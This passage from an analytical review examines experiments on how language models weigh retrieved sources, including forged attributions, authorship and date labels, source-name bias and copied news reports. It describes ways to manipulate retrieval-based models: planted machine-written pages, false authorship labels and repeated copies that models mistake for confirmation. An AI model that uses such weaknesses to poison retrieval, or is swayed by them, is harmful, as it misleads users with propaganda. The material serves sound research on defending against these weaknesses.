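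### Forged reporting and machine-written pages

A forger can also borrow the name of a real publisher. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. In one of the failures, Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France. *Le Point* had never published the story, but pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had circulated a video that imitated the magazine.

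Meta AI warned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. It questioned whether the story was true but did not correct the false attribution. Looking for the story in *Le Point* would have been more useful. In another answer, ChatGPT traced a claim to its origin, noting that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

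The Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created, presents its propaganda as investigations. The think tank Demos tested five models on the foundation's stories, and 16.6% of 3,000 answers supported or amplified them, according to Miller's *AI Manipulation* and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). InternetUA adds that 52% of the answers refuted the stories and 31% used them without mentioning their origin. The answers that omit the origin matter most for external criticism, because the reader cannot tell which source to distrust.

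Language models have made such material cheaper to produce. NPR reports that propagandists have used them to increase the output of at least one pro-Kremlin site. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, which posed as the work of institutions, news outlets and forum users, and people then removed telltale signs. The pages deceived most of the models at least some of the time. The experiment included no comparable fakes by human writers, so it does not show whether machine-written ones are more convincing.

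Machine authorship matters to a historian mainly because of what the author could have known. A language model did not attend the meeting it describes or interview the witnesses, so its account is second-hand at best, and an "eyewitness report" that it made up is a forgery. Machine authorship matters less when a model accurately paraphrases an encyclopaedia entry, because the paraphrase contains the same information as the entry.

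Abolghasemi tested whether models treat such paraphrases differently. The experiment, which first appeared in 2024 as *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and an early version of GPT-4 a question and ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. Llama 3 had paraphrased some of the documents. Each document carried a label naming its author as a human or a language model, and the labels were sometimes false. The measure of bias was

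bias = score with the relevant document labelled human and the others machine − score with the labels reversed,

averaged over the questions. The score was either precision, here the share of the model's citations that went to the relevant document, or recall, the share of questions for which it cited that document. The clearest results come from a version in which people had written all ten documents and only the labels changed.

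| Model | Precision: relevant document labelled machine | Precision: labelled human | Recall: labelled machine | Recall: labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 52.3% | 71.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 57.4% | 69.6% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 | 65.8% | 69.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

All three models cited better when the right document was labelled as human-written. The same happened when a machine had paraphrased all ten documents, and when human names replaced the word "human". The bias ranged from about 3 to 18 percentage points across the main comparisons. Earlier studies had suggested that models prefer machine-written text. Those findings need not conflict with Abolghasemi's, because a model could prefer that style and still favour documents labelled as human-written.

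The models were instructed to cite whichever documents contained the answer, so the authorship label should have made no difference. They also had no evidence that the label was true. Abolghasemi notes that someone could exploit the bias by adding authorship information to their own pages. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Dates and later versions

Dates have a similar effect. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance to a question. They then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the one in last place, and had the models rank the passages again. For the top K places, they calculated

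year shift = (1/K) Σ (year at rank i after − year at rank i before).

The top ten passages became newer for every model, by 0.8 years for Qwen2.5-72B to 4.8 years for Llama 3 8B, depending on the set of questions. This average effect was modest, since ranking by date alone would have reversed the order and made the top ten 90 years newer. Some individual passages moved much further, one of them by 95 places. In a separate test, four open models chose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant. Dating the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025 reversed up to a quarter of the choices on average.

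Many of these dates were impossible, because the passages came from web pages and there were no web pages in 1926. A historian would have rejected them at once, but the models could not do so because the prompt allowed only a ranking. Real dates on web pages can also be misleading. Fang and colleagues note that most updates make only minor changes but still reset the date on the page.

Models would be wrong to prefer newer documents for every question. The latest guideline is normally the right source for a drug dose, but a historian would prefer the report of a battle written nearest the event.

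Models may also be unable to tell from an old document's text that it has been replaced or retracted. A guideline cannot mention the later guideline that replaced it, and a research article may circulate unchanged after its journal has retracted it, though both are genuine and may be correctly dated. Unmarked alterations are no easier to detect from the text. When Abbas and colleagues altered a date in every retrieved passage, the small models they tested usually adopted the altered date. A system has to consult something outside the document to discover a replacement, retraction or alteration.

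### What provenance records can prove

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, and people use it mostly for images, video and audio.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash, h = H(file), a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It writes a record m, which contains h and statements such as who made the file, with what tool and what edits followed.
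3. It signs the record with a secret key, producing s = Sign(secret key, m).
4. The reader's software recomputes the hash and uses the matching public key to check the signature. A certificate links that key to a name.

If both checks succeed, the holder of the key signed this record, and nobody has changed the file since. These checks would have exposed the Donation, because an eighth-century forger could not have signed with Constantine's key. They would also have exposed the imitation of *Le Point* if the magazine had signed all its videos and viewers had known to expect a signature. A missing credential currently proves little, since most documents never had one and many websites remove them from uploaded files.

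Retrieval also complicates checking signatures, because the hash covers the file as the publisher signed it and will not match a passage that software has cut out and converted to plain text. The system therefore has to check the signature before it splits the document, then store the result with every passage.

A web archive provides evidence from a third party. If the Wayback Machine saved a page on 3 May, that version existed by 3 May, though it may be much older. If the copies saved on 3 May and 10 June differ, the page changed between those dates. Langlois and Seignobos likewise date a text by placing it between two events. If an archive has no copy of a page, that proves nothing, because archives miss many pages. A saved copy may be incomplete, or combine a page with images saved on another day.

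Catalogue records are the best help in identifying editions. A good library record for *Der Giftpilz* would list Hiemer as the author, Streicher's firm as the publisher and 1938 as the date. A separate record for a reprint would identify the new publisher and might mention the added preface. For journal articles, publishers can attach a correction or retraction notice to the DOI record. But a catalogue record describes the copy the cataloguer saw, and someone still has to establish that the digital file matches it. Members of the public who upload files often write the descriptions themselves.

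All these records concern origin, date and alteration. If the Russian Ministry of Defence had signed its statement about Volnoye, the signature would prove that the ministry issued it, but the statement would still be false.

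## How do models judge whether a source is reliable?

Internal criticism requires information about an author's interests and access to the events described, which a retrieval system seldom has. Often the system has little more than the source's name, and several experiments have measured how much the name affects a model's judgment of reliability.

### Invented sources, invented facts

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the facts and the sources so that models could not rely on prior knowledge of either. Each of the 7,440 test items contains two tables about the same fictional person, event or organisation. The tables differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions are equally plausible. The researchers attributed the tables to four kinds of source: government agencies such as a civil registry, newspapers whose names combined a word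 like "Herald" with a fictional town, private people with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose between the two answers.

The measure compares the choice with and without the attributions:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | the same tables without sources)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. A positive value means that A's source attracted the model more than B's source did. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first table would cancel out.

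The tests covered 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was government first, newspapers second, and private people and social media accounts last. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both private people and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

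This ranking may be sensible, because the researchers matched each government agency to the subject. For example, they attributed facts about people to a civil registry. A registry records births, so it has better access to a date of birth than a newspaper does. The models may therefore have responded to the agency's access to the facts, as a historian would, or only to its official status. Attributing a building's height to the civil registry would help separate the two explanations.

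A historian with two equally plausible tables and no sources would decline to choose between them. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", ten of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 30% for tables without sources. The highest average was 59%, for Qwen2.5-32B.

Developers also cannot learn how a model will treat sources just by asking it. The researchers asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models expressed the same preference as before, but more strongly. In 38, they reversed it.

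### When the weaker source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media answer extra backing against a single government table. The figures are averages over the 13 models.

| Backing for the social media answer | Change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different account | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
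| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points |

Either form of repetition made every model prefer the social media answer, but naming a second account without repeating the table did not. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, which a historian would ignore unless it came from another independent witness. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

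Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to imitate an unchanged copy of itself. The copy, called the teacher, saw each conflict without repetition. The student saw it both with and without repetition, and the training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second teaches it to answer as if nothing had been repeated. The training examples used newspapers and private people, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts.

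Schuster and colleagues report that their training method, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Both figures come from conflicts between a government table and an unattributed one. In conflicts between government and social media sources, the bias fell by 78.3%, but the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. The researchers do not know whether the method would work on ordinary documents. The method also preserves a model's original preferences whether or not they are justified.

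### Familiar names

With real publishers, a model can draw on what it learned about them in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which were either small or from 2025 or earlier. One experiment used AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

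Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlet names on the articles noticeably changed which ones they chose, and right-leaning articles did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Khan and colleagues conclude that source preferences can sometimes completely override content. Instructing the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. The smaller models showed weaker preferences.

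The models clearly did not follow the instruction. Preferring certain outlets is not necessarily a mistake, though, since some are more careful than others and the experiment had no correct answers.

Some of the preferences were sensible. When choosing between papers with equivalent content, models picked the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was medicine and 19% of the time if it was computer vision. Others were harder to defend. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name but only 53% under its X handle. Models also valued an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its age in years or its founding year.

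In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, as they ran real web searches for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. An LLM judge that could not see the sources recorded which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers first identified the websites each model favoured or avoided by comparing results that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which the model selected only one result, and one of the two met one fewer requirement than the other.

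The model selected the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects) when that result came from a site it favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. Errors by the judge may explain some of these choices, but would not explain the gap between 68% and 2%.

The website's name alone affected which results models chose. When the researchers swapped the displayed sources of two scholarly results and left their text unchanged, models selected a result 9 to 21 percentage points more often under the favoured source. Choosing a shop is different from judging whether a source is reliable, but the scholarly results show that a preference for certain sources also affects which papers a model presents to the user.

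Training can make a model favor one source even when its content is no better than another's. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time if the two products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half the examples, the models showed no preference.

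A past record is useful when a buyer cannot inspect the goods, but here both products were in view.

### Track records and impossible numbers

Models can recognise the more reliable source and still ignore the difference when they answer. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how often this changed the model's choice.

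Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the sources make errors independently, and that each source's record gives its chance of being right this time. If the answers were equally likely beforehand, then

odds in favour of the better source = (7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7 to 1.

A reader who accepted these assumptions would always choose the better source's answer, so swapping the two sources' records would change how often the reader chose a given answer by 100 percentage points. A more cautious reader might think eight reports were a small sample and estimate the two chances as 80% and 50%. The odds would still be 4 to 1, and the reader would make the same choice.

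| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice when the records were exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues do not treat any of these choices as wrong, and they warn that relying more on one clue does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Still, some models were influenced by things that should not matter, such as the order of the reports in the prompt. Changing that order changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by 43.7 points, while exchanging the records changed it by 0.7.

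Its behaviour improved when the researchers restated the relevant facts before the question, which raised the effect of exchanging the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points on the full set of 500 scenarios. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still ignored the records.

A historian also checks whether a witness's account is possible. In Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimate a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagrees with the others and describes its method. In some versions it also gives statistics that are impossible for the study it describes. For example, it reports a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a share near 75%, the width should be about

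2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points, nearly 60 times as wide.

When the models reviewed this claim by itself, every one of them identified the flaw in at least 95% of trials. Pradhan and Goley then measured how far the source moved the model's estimate in the full conversation:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenting figure − average of the other sources)

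Across three subjects, the dissenting source influenced Claude Opus 4.5 about as much when its statistics were impossible (0.67) as when they were valid (0.68). Claude Sonnet 4.5 once called the narrow interval suspicious but still gave the source significant weight. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models respond to the style of sound analysis and do not check the numbers.

That conclusion is too strong for the customer example, where the flaw was easiest to see. In that example, the source had 66% of the total influence on Sonnet 4.5 when its statistics were valid, and 44% when they were either impossible or absent. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also gave impossible statistics about the same credit as no statistics, which is the standard Pradhan and Goley propose. The averages look worse partly because one of the other flaws, an impossible p-value in a marketing study, was hard to detect even in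 isolation. Opus 4.5 identified it only 15% of the time.

Pradhan and Goley also report that prompts to check the numbers made models discount valid statistics as well as impossible ones. But when given a checklist of the exact tests to run, GPT-5.4 reduced the influence of impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26 and of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. A user would seldom know which flaw to put on the checklist. A historian might go further than the proposed standard and treat an impossible figure as a reason to doubt the rest of the source.

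### What chat assistants cite

In the second half of 2025, Vykopal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. The claims covered health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. The researchers put each claim to every assistant in six ways, three times posing as a person checking it and three times as a person who believed it. They used the assistants' ordinary public interfaces, through which the assistants searched the web.

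The researchers rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run American site that assesses news outlets. The percentages of credible and non-credible sources cover only rated websites, and the remaining rated sources fell between the two groups.

| Assistant | Sources per chat | Credible | Non-credible | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
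| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

A small percentage of bad citations can affect many conversations when an assistant cites 20 pages at a time. The share of GPT-4o's citations that went to non-credible sources rose to 4.6% on the war in Ukraine. Posing as a believer had a smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's share across all subjects from 1.8% to 2.7%.

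The share of factual statements supported by the cited pages ranged from 74% for Qwen Chat to 86% for Perplexity. At most 1.4% of any assistant's statements relied on non-credible sources. But when Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible source, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sources.

GPT-5 used its "thinking" mode in about a tenth of its conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The extra reasoning may have helped, but GPT-5 switched the mode on itself, so the questions may also have been different.

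These rates probably overstate how well the assistants do on ordinary questions, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and their websites supplied between 16% and 35% of the citations. The ratings are also crude, because government websites counted as credible simply for being government websites. The Russian Ministry of Defence would count as a credible source for its false statement about Volnoye, unless it had a lower rating of its own.

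### Describing a source instead of scoring it

Schlichtkrull proposes giving the model a media background check, a short text on a publisher's ownership, funding, slant and record of errors. These are the facts that a historian would use to judge the publisher's tendency. To study whether models could write such texts, he collected 6,709 of them from Media Bias/Fact Check, with the site's ratings removed. His system produces a new one in four steps:

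1. A language model drafts the check from parametric memory, given only the publisher's name.
2. A program runs seven standard web searches on different aspects of the publisher and takes the top 30 results from each.
3. A smaller model looks through the results for answers to set questions, such as how the publisher is funded.
4. The language model adds the answers to the draft, one at a time.

Eleven researchers in language technology took part in two experiments. In the first, they answered questions using two web pages that disagreed, sometimes with generated background checks. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), they rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with the checks and 2.88 without. The checks made no statistically significant difference to how hard the questions were to answer.

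In the second experiment, GPT-4 answered each question from a single page, once with a background check on the publisher and once without. Participants preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer without it in 26, with 29 ties. They also rated answers with the check as less misleading (1.57 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale).

The evidence that the checks improved understanding is weaker. Participants found the answer with the check more informative on the topic in 69 comparisons, found the other answer more informative in 56, and rated the two equal in 95. Schlichtkrull reports this result as significant, but chance could easily produce a split of 69 to 56 (a sign test gives p ≈ 0.28). The participants were also specialists, and the study did not grade the answers for accuracy. The study does show that these readers wanted to know about a publisher's slant,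 and that GPT-4 could use that information when it was provided.

Writing accurate checks is harder. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, compiled 21,921 web documents on 200 news outlets, so that researchers can compare models without paying for live searches whose results keep changing. They scored each generated check against the one on Media Bias/Fact Check:

fact recall = facts on which the generated check agrees with the reference / facts taken from the reference

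The error rate is the share of those facts on which the two texts disagree.

| Model | Recall without retrieval | Recall with retrieval | Errors without retrieval | Errors with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.9% | 28.2% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
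| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.7% | 27.0% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.9% | 26.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.5% | 24.6% | 6.9% | 7.6% |

No model reached 30%, and retrieval usually helped only a little. The collection included the pages the volunteers had cited whenever the researchers could retrieve them, so missing documents don't fully explain the low scores. The models may have failed to find the right passages or to use them.

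However, recall against a volunteer's text is an imperfect measure. A model gets no credit for finding an important fact that the volunteers missed, and it loses credit for contradicting them when they are wrong. Their work also has gaps. Media Bias/Fact Check covered 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments with people, and nine of those 29 entries were incomplete or lacked crucial information.

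The scoring also introduces errors. When Schlichtkrull compared the reference texts with themselves, recall was 84.1% instead of 100%. The program's 42 templates for extracting facts captured only about 60% of the facts in a sample of references. They also give equal weight to an editor's name and to state ownership, though ownership usually matters far more to a reader deciding whether to believe a report.

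In a study by Nichols and colleagues, two of the researchers rated 108 checks written with retrieval. Most were clear and relevant, but fewer were informative or easy to verify. Checks of local newspapers fared worst, with 71% scoring 0 or 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One check cited the lack of any public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check, which could mean that the newspaper is accurate or that nobody has checked it.

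A background check is also a document that may be wrong. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that checking its sources would require further background checks, without end. Historians have the same problem, and they stop at sources they have reason to accept.

### One score, or a judgement for each question?

The simplest alternative is to give every publisher a fixed reliability score. Looking up a score takes almost no work, whereas investigating an author's access and interests can take several searches for every statement. A fixed score also doesn't change with the order of the documents or the number of times a claim appears, both of which affected models in the experiments above. And anyone can read a published list of scores and challenge an entry, while Khan and colleagues needed a series of controlled experiments to uncover their models' preferences.

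Historians object that reliability belongs to individual statements and depends on what the reader wants to know. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would get this case wrong. Schuster and colleagues therefore reject a perfect ranking that holds in every context, and note that outside interests can capture institutions.

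An average can also hide the cases in which an author's interest matters most. Suppose that a newspaper is right in 96% of its reports on most subjects but only 60% of those about its owner's companies. If 2% of its reports concern those companies, its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 60% ≈ 95%.

A score of 95% would be correct for the newspaper as a whole and far too high for a user asking about the owner.

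Fixed scores also favour publishers that have already been rated. A local newspaper may have no score even when it had the only reporter at a council meeting, and Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that existing ratings may reflect regional or cultural bias. It is reasonable to leave unrated sources out of an evaluation, but a retrieval system that left them out of its answers could miss the best source.

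A fixed score is still a useful starting point when nothing else is known, as long as evidence about the particular statement can override it. Models already make some adjustments of this kind, as they did for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but they don't give reasons that the user can examine. A background check provides some of these reasons. Someone can write it once for each publisher, with almost as little effort as assigning a score. If it names a newspaper's owner, a model or a reader can tell when a question involves the owner's interests.

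## Do models mistake copies for independent confirmation?

Reports copied from one original count as one source, however reliable their publishers are. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma et al.) gives two examples of false stories that spread through copying, the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. A model that reads several retrieved pages is likely to find copies among them, because a search for similar texts tends to return copies together.

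### What a copy is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports it, or odds of 1 to 9, and a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4, while a copy leaves them unchanged because the copyist would have repeated the report whether or not the claim was true.

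three independent reports: 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of about 0.88

one report and two copies: 1/9 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/9, a probability of about 0.31

A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be fairly sure of a claim that is probably false.

Many real reports fall between these extremes. Suppose that a witness is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and that three reporters interview her separately, each passing on her answer correctly 90% of the time. One report multiplies the odds that the reported answer is true by about 2.8, and three that agree multiply them by about 3.98. The extra reports help by making a reporting error less likely, but no number of them can raise the factor above 4, the factor for hearing the answer directly from the witness.

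| How the reader counts the three reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| As one report | 24% |
| Correctly, as three accounts of one witness | 31% |
| As three independent reports | 72% |

Counting each source once is therefore a safe rule but not an exact one. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) notes that most tests of double counting in language models repeat an item exactly, so counting it once gives the right answer. When reports from a shared source contain errors of their own, the same rule discards some evidence.

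### How shared errors reveal copying

Readers seldom see one author copying another, so they have to infer it, as editors of ancient texts do with manuscripts. If two manuscripts share the correct wording, that is weak evidence that one was copied from the other, since each scribe could have taken it from any good manuscript. If they share a nonsensical word or leave out the same line, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied a manuscript that already had the mistake. Editors give less weight to shared mistakes that scribes easily make on their own, such as skipping from one word to the same word a line later.

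Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned the idea into a formula for databases. Let ε be the chance that a source working on its own gives a false value, n the number of equally likely false values, and c the chance that a copier copies any given value. If the two sources are independent,

P(same true value) = (1 − ε)²

P(same false value) = ε²/n

If one copies from the other,

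P(same true value) = (1 − ε)c + (1 − ε)²(1 − c)

P(same false value) = εc + (ε²/n)(1 − c)

Suppose each source errs 20% of the time, there are ten possible false values, and a copier copies 80% of the time.

| What the two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.1608 | about 40 |
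| Different values | 0.356 | 0.0712 | 0.2 |

One shared error is as strong a sign of copying as about 20 shared truths. A shared error is weaker evidence when fewer errors are possible. With only two possible false values, its likelihood ratio for copying falls from about 40 to about 8, which is why editors discount mistakes that are easy to make independently.

A program must know which values are false to detect copying, but the purpose of detecting copying is to find out which values are false. Dong and colleagues therefore have the program alternate between the two tasks, using each estimate to improve the other. They illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only one source is entirely correct. Another has several errors, and two more copy it, so a simple majority vote is wrong about three of the scientists. Once the program identifies the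 copiers by their shared errors, it can ignore them, and the vote is right about four. Giving more weight to the more accurate source settles the fifth. A program that estimated accuracy without looking for copying would rate the sources that agree on the errors as the most accurate.

Dong and colleagues also give a copier part of a vote, because it may have found some values itself. In the example with an 80% copying rate, a source that copies from one other source gets a fifth of a vote.

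The formula does not show who copied whom. It works best when the sources cover many of the same facts, but a retrieval system answering one question may have only one fact to compare. If the encyclopaedia entry and the travel blog both date the Donation of Constantine to 757–767, the agreement is weak evidence of copying, but also containing the same misspelling of Scheffer-Boichorst's name would be much stronger evidence.

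### Copies in the news

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common copies are in the news. They sampled 200,000 English articles published from 2017 to 2019 by 6,877 outlets. A program divided the opening of each article into overlapping sequences of five words and estimated

similarity = sequences found in both articles / sequences found in either article.

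It linked two articles from different outlets if this was about 0.6 or more, and joined linked articles into copy chains. Of the articles, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 12,243 chains had only two outlets, but 165 had more than ten. The researchers regard 18.9% as a lower bound because their sample was about 28% of the full collection and many matching articles were missing from it.

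The researchers also examined 150 of the linked pairs and judged 123 to be real cases of copying. Of these, 52 were agency stories, 40 were articles shared by newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated material. Most of the rest were press releases. A reader who looked only for agency credits would miss more than half of the real cases. The 27 mistaken links came from standard text such as login notices, and deleting lines that recur across many articles removed nearly all of them. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing its answers and agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was a real case of copying.

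### What three copies do to a judge

Metales and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges treat copies as confirmation. They wrote claims about invented people, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. They attributed reports of these claims to invented outlets and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

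| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation. Going from one report to three changed Llama 3.2's verdict from false to true on 52 claims and never the other way. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 22 verdicts to true and 12 to false, which was not a statistically significant increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged almost every claim true after just one report. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, as expected when the reports are the only evidence. All four date from 2025 or earlier.

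Copies had less effect when a claim contradicted information the models had learned in training. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of such claims from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%.

The results are harder to interpret when models must answer "true" or "false", because a careful reader with one unverified report would choose neither. But copies had a similar effect when the models could also answer "unsure". phi4 called 33% of the false claims true after one report and 96% after three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 11% and 59%.

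In further tests with all three copies from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims, so it was influenced by the number of outlets and not by repetition alone. phi4 accepted 62%, so it was influenced by both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording, accepting every false claim that came in three differently worded reports, compared with 76% for identical ones. Different wording is a reasonable sign that reports are independent, but it is easy to fake.

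Even when the identical reports came from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. Metales and colleagues suggest that the models may have discounted the reports because three rival news organizations had published identical text. Langlois and Seignobos would have distrusted the reports for the same reason.

### Telling the judge about the copies

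The simplest remedy is a note in the prompt. The one in the table stated that all the reports the judge saw were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. It made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. It had only a partial effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three copies, but with ten the model's acceptance fell to 20%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted a single report 64% of the time and should have treated three copies the same way, but with the note it accepted no claims, true or false. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning rather than using it to count sources. The forced choice exaggerates the problem, though. When the model could answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of claims with one report and for all claims with the note.

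When the researchers added a note labelling three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance dropped from 100% to 36%. Falsely labelling identical copies as independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore hard to deceive with false claims of independence, but a note that mistakenly attributes reports to a single source could make it reject true news.

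A table of each report's original source, given to the judge without instructions for using it, worked better than the note for two of the models. Acceptance fell to 42% for Llama 3.2 and 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither the table nor the note had an effect on phi4.

### One report from each chain

Metales and colleagues built a filter that shows a judge only the earliest report from each detected chain of copies, so that the judge cannot count the later ones as confirmation. They tested it on a simulated stream of news, from which a small model learned whatever the judge accepted. In a retrieval system, such a filter would run after search and before writing.

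In the most realistic version of the test, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran their copy detectors on the text. False claims spread through reprints, rewrites by a language model, rewrites with invented details, and pairs of sources that colluded without copying each other. The table gives the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Judge and evidence | True claims | False: reprints | False: rewrites | False: rewrites with invented details | False: collusion |
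|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| phi4, one per chain | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 30% |

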